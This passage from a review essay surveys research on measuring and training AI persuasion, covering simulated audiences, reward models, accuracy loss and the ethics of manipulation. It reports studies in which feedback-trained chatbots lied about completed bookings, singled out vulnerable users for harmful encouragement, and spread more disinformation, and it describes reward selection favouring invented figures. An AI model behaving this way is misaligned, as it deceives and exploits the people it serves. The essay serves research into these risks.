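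Some experiments almost invite models to play along. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tells the target model that it is a participant in an experiment, shows it other participants' wrong answers, and requires a single-letter answer. Huang and colleagues gave some models instructions describing them as having low self-esteem. With these instructions, GPT-4o mini's robustness on general facts fell from 84% to 65%, while Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 58% to 62%. GPT-4o mini may have been acting the part it was given, so the fall is weak evidence of how it would behave without those instructions.

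The remedies tested in Robinson's study also suggest why models follow bad advice. A warning about the adviser should help a model that is merely deferring, but not one that finds the arguments convincing. The warning raised performance under bad advice by 25 points in shopping and 28 in browsing, but by less than 1 point in coding. The harness, which keeps the adviser's arguments away from the copies that judge and choose, raised coding performance by 22.5 points. The models may therefore have deferred too readily in shopping and browsing, but been convinced by the bad arguments in coding. The study had only ten coding tasks, so this hypothesis needs testing in a larger experiment.

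## Can language models stand in for a human audience?

Researchers can also ask a language model to play a human target. They describe a person, such as a retired Republican nurse from Ohio, then show the model a message and have it answer as that person would. Simulated targets are cheap and fast. Moore and colleagues took just over three months to collect 255 conversations between people and an AI persuader, and paid $2.50 for most of them. They ran 7,290 conversations with simulated targets to compare six persuaders. Simulation also puts nobody at risk. The persuader in their experiments was allowed to lie, which matters much less when the target is simulated.

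A language model can match a human audience well in one respect and poorly in others, so whether it can stand in for people depends on the use. Someone planning an experiment needs it to predict the average effect of a message, while someone choosing between ten adverts only needs it to rank them correctly. A campaign looking for persuadable people needs it to predict how people differ in their responses. A developer improving a chatbot's arguments needs it to predict how beliefs change during a conversation, including whether people move back toward their earlier views.

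### Predicting average effects

The most encouraging results are for average effects. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of Americans, showed it the text from each version of an experiment and had it answer the survey question. They then averaged the simulated answers for each version and used the difference between versions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the predictions and the real results was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters' predictions.

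The later version of the study, in *Nature*, found that correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 wasn't simply remembering published results. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but still about as high as those of pooled experts. The drop matters to anyone choosing between messages. Across experiments on many subjects, a forecaster can do well partly by knowing which opinions people change easily, but that knowledge doesn't help to rank ten adverts for the same policy.

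The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley, an economics researcher, points out in a commentary on the *Nature* version. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it could lead a team to plan too small an experiment. If the team expects an effect of 6 points and the real one is 3, it will have recruited a quarter of the people it needs.

Other tests give similar success rates. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but was less accurate on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from well-known economics papers, which are likely to be in a model's training data. *Using Language Models to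 Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o take part in three foreign-policy experiments, both alone and in groups that discussed the decision. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time, and the human results had been in print since 2022, so they may also have been in the training data.

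Most checks of a simulation compare its answers with real people's, but realistic answers don't guarantee an accurate estimate of a message's effect. Suppose people average 50 without a message and 53 with it. A model that gives 40 and 43 is 10 points too low both times but gets the effect exactly right. A model that gives 50 and 58 is closer to people's answers, but it puts the effect at 8 points instead of 3.

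*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. Li and Ji took an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate interventions or none, and had three small language models answer as each participant. The language models came nearly as close to people's answers as standard regression models did, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regression models. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the effect estimates got worse in eight of nine comparisons.

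The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's answers the correlation was 0.39, and it reached 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to behaviour. An audience simulated this way would be misleading about the British petitions, where the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were no better at getting signatures.

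A safer approach is to combine simulated answers with human ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* favours this over replacing people, which it finds unreliable. In its simplest form, the combined estimate is

simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in a small sample,

where the small sample contains real people and their simulated counterparts. If the model doubles every effect, the term in brackets removes the exaggeration. How much precision this adds depends on r, the correlation between simulated and real answers. Even with the best weighting and unlimited simulations, the variance falls only by a share of r². At a correlation of 0.3, 500 people become as informative as about 550, and at 0.7 they become as informative as about 980. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers sometimes improved estimates from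 an unrepresentative human sample, which fits a modest gain.

### Paying a chatbot for nothing

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to con another into handing over imaginary money, by any means and for no particular cause, and the score is how often it succeeds. To check whether that score reflects the risk to people, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, put people in the victim's place. Participants talked to an agent built on GPT-4o for six to ten turns, then decided whether to pay it any amount up to $100. In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay, while OpenAI had reported a success rate of up to 57% between models. Fan and colleagues conclude that tests between models may overstate human susceptibility.

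That is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The control group for this scenario had only about 40 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The persuaders probably differed too. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a news report on OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5 did far better than OpenAI's other models at getting money out of GPT-4o, by asking for modest sums. The 57% is the highest rate, so it probably belongs to GPT-4.5, while the people faced the weaker GPT-4o. On the other hand, participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, and they would presumably have paid less often if real money had been at stake.

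MakeMePay was one of three scenarios in an experiment on LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model being trained. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the reply that earns a higher reward. Of the 274 participants, 141 took the tutorial and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then faced one of three agents: the MakeMePay agent, a chatbot collecting for Save the Children, or a booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. Across the three scenarios, the tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 65%. If the same reduction in odds applied to MakeMePay alone, the share who paid would fall from 32% to about 22%.

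The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant in general, since persuasion also succeeded less often for the charity. This is another difficulty for simulated targets. Two groups with the same ages, politics and education differed in persuadability because of what they had done 15 minutes earlier. A model could reproduce that difference only if its input described the tutorial and it could predict the tutorial's effect.

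### Why a correct average doesn't show who moves

Even a simulation that got every average right might contain no information about who is persuadable. The effect of message m on person i can be written as

τₘᵢ = μₘ + δᵢ + γₘᵢ.

Here μₘ is the message's average effect, δᵢ is how much more or less than average this person moves, regardless of the message, and γₘᵢ is how well this message suits this person. The correlation of 0.85 concerns only μₘ. A simulator that moved every simulated person by μₘ would predict all the averages perfectly while treating everyone as equally persuadable. A campaign needs δᵢ to find persuadable people and γₘᵢ to tailor messages. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a simulation that correctly predicts that people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, but does not identify who is most sensitive to the description.

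Researchers can run the same simulated person with and without the message and calculate the message's effect on the simulation, Y(1) − Y(0). They can't observe the human it imitates under both conditions, so they can check such predictions only by comparing groups.

Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted effects fairly well in all demographic groups, with somewhat better accuracy for white and Republican samples. But if groups respond to a message in much the same way, as Coppock argues, the overall average already predicts the effect in each group well, so GPT-4 could achieve this accuracy without capturing how the groups differ.

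Interactions, such as a message moving young people further than old people, are a harder test for language models. According to *The AI interviewer*, the study by Cui and colleagues reproduced only 47% of interactions, compared with 76% of main effects. Interactions take much larger samples to detect, so some of the original ones may have been flukes, and the low rate may not be entirely due to the model.

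Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. If they also exaggerated group differences in responses to messages, a campaign relying on them would overestimate the gain from writing separately for each group. Digital twins, which are models given information about one real person, don't seem to solve the problem. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were based on, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in preregistered comparisons between twins and their human counterparts.

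A direct test would have a model predict how much each participant in a randomised experiment will change their views. Researchers would then compare the actual treatment effect in the half predicted to change most with the effect in the half predicted to change least.

### Belief during a conversation

Before building a simulated target, Moore and colleagues collected human data to compare it with. They asked 84 people for their belief after each of GPT-5's messages and found two groups, which differed in when belief changed as well as by how much. One group of 44 people stayed close to their starting point throughout, moving about 4 points on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on, drifted part of the way back, and ended about 44 points from where they began.

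An experiment that measured opinions only before and after the conversation would miss the early jump and the partial return. It isn't clear that there are two kinds of people, because the researchers told a clustering method to find two groups, and it would have done so even if people varied smoothly from stubborn to pliable. All 84 conversations were about whether social media are making people stupid. Most participants agreed strongly at the start, and those who agreed most were more likely to be in the group whose opinions changed. Their ratings had more room to drop, and their first ratings were also the most likely to have overstated their real opinion.

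The other human findings also rest on small samples. The control group had nine people, though the effect of persuasion was still clear. The finding that persuaders did worse when they stressed their own credibility comes from 32 conversations and only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The same pattern appeared in 750 of the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, but neither analysis randomised the style of argument, so persuaders may have started citing credentials because the conversation was going badly.

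Conversations between models may follow a different course from those between people. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (*How Do LLMs Persuade?*, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small Llama model to recognise successful persuasion, then applied them to each turn of a conversation. When people asked each other to give to charity, the signs of success or failure were clearest in the middle of the conversation. When GPT models persuaded each other, they were clearest in the last turn or two. Some of this difference arises because people finish with small talk and goodbyes, while the simulated targets tended to finish with a verdict.

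### A target made of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues suspected that a plain model makes a poor target for persuasion because nothing forces it to keep track of its beliefs. Their PersuasionTrace framework includes an alternative target whose beliefs are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements with probabilities. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. They built a separate network for each of 27 claims, with an average of between three and four related beliefs per claim. One language model generated the beliefs and links, and another generated the probabilities, so the networks represent models' predictions of what people think.

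After each message from the persuader, the simulator uses a language model to split the message into separate arguments and score each one for its direction, its relevance to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or credibility. Each simulated person responds to only one of these three kinds of appeal. The simulator then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

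When an argument supports a belief, the update multiplies the belief's odds by 1 + f·u, where f is the argument's force and u, between 0 and 1, is how clearly it points for or against the belief. When an argument opposes the belief, the update divides the odds by the same factor. Suppose the simulated person thinks it 40% likely that short videos reduce attention spans, and reads a supporting argument with a force of 0.5 and a u of 0.8. The odds rise from 0.67 to 0.93, and the probability to 48%. If the person would think the main claim 80% likely if short videos do reduce attention spans and 30% likely if they don't, the probability they give the main claim rises from 50% to 54%.

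The researchers compared this target with a plain model and with a model that had read a description of the network but didn't use it to update anything.

| | Network | Plain model | Model told about the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, out of 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in replaying real conversations | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not measured |
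| Rank of a persuader that only restates the claim | 6th of 6 | 2nd of 6 | 1st of 6 | not measured |

The human-likeness scores are less decisive than they look because another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned them after reading transcripts and belief ratings. It gave real people 80 out of 100, so a score of 81 may mean only that the network produces what GPT-5.4 rates as human-like. The human score is also based on 50 conversations, although the paper lists only 32 in the group they came from.

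The replay test is closer to what a persuader needs. It started the simulators from beliefs that real participants had reported, then compared where each simulation ended with where a person who had started from similar beliefs ended. The three simulators were almost equally accurate, with a gap of 0.0025 between the best and worst, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. All three did slightly better than using one person's result to predict another's, but that standard is easy to beat because each person's result includes their own quirks. If results follow a bell curve, guessing the average every time has an error about 30% smaller than using another person's result. The best simulator's error was only 5% smaller, so the test gives no evidence that any of them could predict how a particular person's beliefs would change.

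The other two tests show the plain models' weaknesses more clearly. In one, GPT-5 moved the model given information about the network by 92 points when it started out almost certain that felons shouldn't regain the vote, but couldn't move it at all when it started out equally certain that they should. The last test used a persuader that stated in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false, and gave no reasons. GPT-5's arguments barely moved the plain model on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, but repetition raised its belief from 3% to 92%. Ranked alongside five leading models as a persuader, repetition came second with the plain model, first with the model given information about the network, and last with the network itself.

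A developer who chose a persuader by its success with plain models could therefore pick one that merely repeats itself. Repetition has little effect on the network, because its formula gives little weight to messages without reasons. People may or may not respond the same way. Repetition can make a statement seem truer to them, but no person in the study talked to the persuader that only repeated itself. A comparison with 500 people, half of them talking to GPT-5, would cost about $1,250 at the rate Moore and colleagues paid, and would probably detect a difference of 5 points. If people hardly responded to repetition, the plain models would be the wrong targets for ranking persuaders, and if they responded strongly, the network would be too hard to persuade.

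## What happens when a model is trained on persuasion scores?

Once developers can measure how much a message changes people's views, they can train a model to write more persuasive messages. They may do this deliberately, to sell more or win votes, or by accident, when they train a chatbot to please its users.

### From measurement to objective

The developer first trains a reward model on conversations in which people rated a claim before and after talking to a persuader. The reward model takes the conversation so far and predicts how much the person will have changed their mind by the end. One person's change is mostly noise, but this averages out over tens of thousands of conversations, so the reward model can still learn which kinds of reply tend to come before larger changes.

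A developer can use its predictions in two ways. The persuader can draft several replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one, which leaves the persuader unchanged. Or the developer can train the persuader to write high-scoring replies.

Suppose someone rates a plan to build more homes at 40 out of 100 and says that new residents will overwhelm the local doctors. The persuader drafts three replies, and the reward model predicts the person's final rating after each one. The first reply sympathises and repeats the general case (46). The second gives two correct figures and admits that the evidence on waiting times is mixed (48). The third gives three figures, one of them invented (50). The persuader sends the third because it has the highest predicted rating. The reward model learned from people who mostly couldn't check figures during a conversation, and nothing in its training distinguished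 real figures from invented ones.

The gain from each choice depends on how much the drafts differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the best of twelve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of 0.3 between predicted and true effects, the gain is

0.3 × 0.5 × 1.63 ≈ 0.24 points per reply,

or about 1.7 points over seven replies if the gains add up. The same selection amplifies anything that goes with a high score. If three of the twelve drafts contain a false claim, and such drafts score half a standard deviation higher on average, the persuader will send a false one more than 40% of the time instead of 25%.

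A reward model also learns to predict whatever its training scores measured. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) trained a scorer on 2,697 pairs of short texts, using annotators' judgements of which text in each pair had more persuasive language. A model trained to maximize that scorer's ratings would learn to write text that sounds persuasive, whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

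Singh, Singla and colleagues (*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024) used likes instead. They collected about 1.6 million pairs of similar tweets from company accounts on Twitter. The same account had posted both tweets in a pair within 45 days of each other, and one got many more likes. Their benchmark, PersuasionBench, tests whether a model can pick the more popular tweet and rewrite the less popular one. A 13-billion-parameter model they trained on this data picked correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the much larger GPT-4o.

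Its rewrites also scored higher than GPT-4o's on average, by a margin equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. But the judge was another language model trained on the same tweets, including those reserved for testing, so it may have given higher scores to rewrites that shared its quirks. A like also doesn't necessarily mean anyone was persuaded, since people often like what they already agree with.

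### What made models more persuasive

The largest test of training models on measured belief change is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. About 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, so they could estimate each one's effect separately.

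| Change to the persuader | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
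| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations, and it selected one of at least 12 drafts at each turn. It raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a small model and enough conversation data could therefore match a leading commercial model of the time. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were more alike, so selecting among them made less difference.

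The figure for scale is less certain than it looks. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, ten times the computing power added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which differ in many other ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them presumably came from OpenAI's later training, which the company hasn't described in detail.

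Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, only about 15% remained after five to ten months, which fits with opinions continuing to drift back. The reward model's target was opinion at the end of the conversation, so it was not trained to score replies higher for having lasting effects.

Imitation added almost nothing, which is surprising because the researchers trained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Choosing conversations with the largest changes in opinion may have mostly selected noisy answers and easily persuaded people, not better arguments. The reward model also learned from the failures, so it could compare what worked with what didn't.

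Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that imitation did help. They trained a small Llama model in three stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, and its texts then raised readers' agreement by 0.10 on average. After the second stage, when they trained it on persuasive arguments, its texts raised agreement by 0.18, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A neutral text raised agreement by 0.06.

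However, the comparison model was weak. A model trained on conspiracy websites first has to learn how to argue about Puerto Rican statehood, whereas the models in the British experiments could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade. Imitation may help a model reach ordinary competence but do little after that.

The third stage trained the model to prefer arguments that had moved readers more over arguments for the same claim that had moved them less. This stage had no detectable effect, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.06, so it could have raised the 0.18 by a third. Its training labels also came from noisy changes in readers' ratings. The study's finer comparisons deserve little weight. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text on average, yet in a supplementary analysis it did much better whether readers' starting attitudes were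 low, middle or high. These two results are hard to reconcile.

### Why accuracy fell

In the British experiments, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and had a version with web search rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The reward model cut the share of accurate claims by 2 percentage points in the open models, and the share was nearly 13 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. The instruction to use facts cut the newer GPT-4o's share from 78% to 62%.

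The researchers also selected the combinations of model, training and instructions that they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5. The selected combinations made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16%, or roughly one, inaccurate.

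One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better, so any method that makes a model more persuasive will lead it to make more of them. Another is that facts persuade, and a model that has to produce many of them makes more mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings don't imply that false claims are more persuasive. It suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

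The numbers for GPT-4o fit this idea. The newer version made over 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. If the figures were exactly 25 and 10, the instruction to use facts added 15 claims, of which only about half were accurate.

Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. After controlling for the total number of claims, a higher number of false claims was not associated with greater persuasion. The researchers also told one model to make up information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

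Costello and colleagues had AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories, and their results suggest that making many claims doesn't have to make a model inaccurate. When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still made about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory per conversation. When it argued for a theory, the share of these claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. Much of the inaccuracy was therefore avoidable at 12 claims, but we don't know whether this is also true at 25. An experiment could test this by varying the number of claims and the accuracy instruction separately.

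The number of claims also can't explain most of the gain from the reward model, which added about 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The rest must have come from something else in the chosen replies, such as which facts they used or how they answered objections.

### Winning over a simulated audience

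Collecting tens of thousands of human conversations is expensive, so developers may be tempted to train on simulated people instead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, on three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, each model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

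Training helped in every task, though sometimes by almost nothing. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time. Harmful content also usually increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material, and another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated customers saw only the sales pitches, so they couldn't penalise an invented detail.

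El and Zou report the harms as relative increases, which can make small changes sound large. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. All three runs of the automated check showed this increase. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is three or four more pitches out of 1,024. In two of the three runs, this share didn't change.

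Some harms also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the simulated people's biographies with demographic profiles, campaign statements still became more populist and sales pitches more misleading. But on average, disinformation in campaign statements didn't increase, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly less common. The Llama model's posts contained less disinformation after training with either audience.

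El and Zou tested one result on people. Shown pitches from the Llama model before and after training, people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. That is good evidence that the gain in sales was real, but not that deception produced it. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would have added only about 0.3 points of the 6-point gain. As in the British experiments, the falsehoods look more like a by-product than the source of success, so a developer might be able to remove them with little loss in sales.

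### Learning who can be swayed

A chatbot can learn to influence people even if nobody trains it to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. One assistant with a faulty booking tool learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket when it hadn't, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Another learned to leave out the drawbacks when advising users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. This made them more likely to go ahead and, in the simulation, happier with the chatbot afterwards.

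The most important result for persuadability came from therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues made a few users "gameable", meaning that they approved when the model encouraged a harmful plan. The other users disapproved. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

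An example shows why such a small minority is worth targeting. Suppose gameable users approve 90% of the time if the chatbot encourages them and 20% if it doesn't, while other users approve 20% of the time if it encourages them and 80% if it doesn't.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages no one | 78.8% |
| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 80.2% |

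Training pushes the model towards the last option because each group then gets whatever works best on it, which is also why tailoring can help a campaign. The developer doesn't have to measure anyone's susceptibility or decide to exploit it. The model only needs a cue that separates the groups, and the training still worked when the descriptions no longer said that users were gullible.

This behaviour is hard to detect or remove. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, a model trained with 2% gameable users looked no different from the original. Mixing in safety training data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But with the filter, the booking assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their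 destination.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful advice. Their experiments therefore can't show how many real people would do so, only that if some would, a model can find them without help. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a more capable model would presumably be better at detecting cues.

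Some people seem to be more persuadable than others, in ways a chatbot could notice. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, and used a causal forest to identify the most persuadable participants. They measured the gap in final belief between participants for whom the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and those for whom it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter and 39.1 in the most persuadable. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of being moved in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to move. Politics, age and religiosity made no reliable difference. If a user tells a chatbot that they trust it more than their doctor, that is a much better clue to how persuadable they are than their political party.

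### What an accuracy instruction can do

All these methods reward belief change, and Costello's first two experiments showed that people can move just as far towards a false belief as towards a true one. A persuader trained on belief change alone is therefore not rewarded for favouring the truth.

The accuracy instruction created such a reason. Without it, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. With the instruction, the figures were 4.6 and 11.0. Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of randomising the instruction, but a difference in recruitment is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o became much less persuasive only when arguing for conspiracy theories.

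Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of what it had been. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which it didn't, but these figures imply that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop.

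The later experiment with newer models shows that developers can build in similar behaviour. Four models were allowed to invent evidence and told to promote the theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly did so, raising belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Among the three that complied, Gemini had the highest share of false claims (89%) and the smallest effect, while Claude had the lowest share (41%) and the largest effect. Three models are too few to prove much, but again there is no sign that making more false claims persuades people more.

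An instruction or a habit of refusing is still weaker protection than a better objective. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful too, and training on audience approval made those instructions less effective. An instruction to be truthful also can't stop a model from misleading people with true statements. The accuracy-constrained GPT-4o still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

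### Rewarding accurate belief

The simplest change to the objective is to subtract points for false claims. In the housing example, the reply with the invented figure beat the honest one 50 to 48, so a penalty of 3 points per false claim would make the honest reply win. But the penalty would make the fact-checker part of the reward, and the persuader could learn to exploit its mistakes. It would also leave selective use of true facts unpunished.

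Scoring the person's final belief deals with that problem directly. Write b₀ for the probability the person gave a claim before the conversation, b₁ for the one they gave afterwards, and y for the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reward could be the reduction in squared error:

reward = (b₀ − y)² − (b₁ − y)².

Suppose a conversation raises someone's belief in a claim from 60% to 80%. A score based on belief change gives 20 points whether the claim is true or false. A score based on the reduction in squared error gives 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the claim is true and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it is false. This second score also discourages overstatement. If claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time and nobody can tell which, a model earns the highest average reward by leaving people at 70% rather than 100%.

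Another option is to measure belief after someone else has had a chance to reply. In Costello's first experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Afterwards they believed the theory 5.8 points less than at the start. In the experiment with newer models, corrections did not reduce the effect of arguing against a theory. A score taken after the correction would therefore have penalised the misleading persuader and rewarded the accurate one. Such a score would depend on the corrector being right, and in these experiments the corrector was also an AI.

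The choice of outcome also matters. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while no model that argued for one raised it by more than 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately. A model trained to change posts would therefore have had more to gain from arguing against conspiracy theories than one trained to change private beliefs, although nobody actually published the posts in this study.

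All of these objectives need people, or simulated people who respond as real ones do, and those that score accuracy also need questions with known answers. A model trained on settled questions might learn to defend whatever most sources say, and would then do badly where the sources are wrong. It could also learn to push people towards true beliefs by frightening or flattering them, because the squared error is the same however they came to believe something. Most of the 707 issues in the British experiments were matters of policy, where nobody can set y to 1 or 0. A developer could still score what people believe about the relevant facts, such as how many homes a plan would build, without rewarding the model for changing whether they support the plan.

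## What limits do ethics and law set on using these measures?

Whether someone should use a measure of persuadability depends on how they learned about the target, what they do with the knowledge and who gets hurt. Philosophers have focused on how the influence works. Legislators have mostly also required harm before prohibiting it, so the law permits some influence that most philosophers would call manipulative.

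### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

On one long-standing account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as when a shop plays slow music so that customers linger. On another, it is influence that exploits a weakness, such as grief or addiction. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which steers someone's decision by acting on their vulnerabilities without their awareness. In 2024, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues proposed an account based on the process of persuasion. They distinguish the harm that results from what an AI persuades someone to do from the harm done by how it persuades them, for example through false rapport or deception.

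The accounts give different verdicts on three uses of information about persuadability:

| Is it manipulation? | Vaccine message fitted to a person's worries | Sales pitch timed to loneliness | Susceptibility score used to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, if it answers the worry with evidence | Unclear, because the pitch may be accurate | No |
| Exploiting weakness | No, unless it inflames the worry | Yes | No |
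| Hidden influence | Possibly, if the agency inferred the worry secretly | Yes, unless the seller admits it | Only if the bank secretly steers customers |
| Process-based | Only if it deceives or pressures | Yes, if it uses false rapport or pressure | Depends on what the bank does next |

Suppose a mother tells a health agency that she worries about fever after vaccination, and the agency sends her accurate figures on it. None of the accounts gives a reason to object. If the agency instead inferred her worry from her searches, part of the influence would be hidden. But she could still judge as well as before, and wanting an answer to a question isn't much of a vulnerability. The better objection concerns privacy, because the agency read her searches.

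The sales pitch is a hard case for the first account because every claim in it may be true and the customer may think it over, yet the seller has chosen a moment when the customer is less likely to refuse. Under the hidden-influence account, this is wrong only until the seller admits it. But a message saying "You seem lonely tonight, and lonely people buy more" would disclose the tactic and might still work on some people, so openness can't be the only test.

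The fraud score doesn't influence anyone by itself. If the bank phones a customer and explains why a payment looks suspicious, it gives them a reason to reconsider. Benefiting a person isn't enough to justify acting on their weakness, since persuaders can nearly always claim to do so. An agency that invents a statistic to get someone vaccinated may improve their health and still wrong them. El-Sayed's account explains why, and it also lets a reviewer check a transcript for invented facts before anyone is harmed. The account is weaker on building rapport and adapting to the listener, which good teachers also do, so the reviewer still has to judge how a chatbot uses these methods.

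### The same score can protect or expose people

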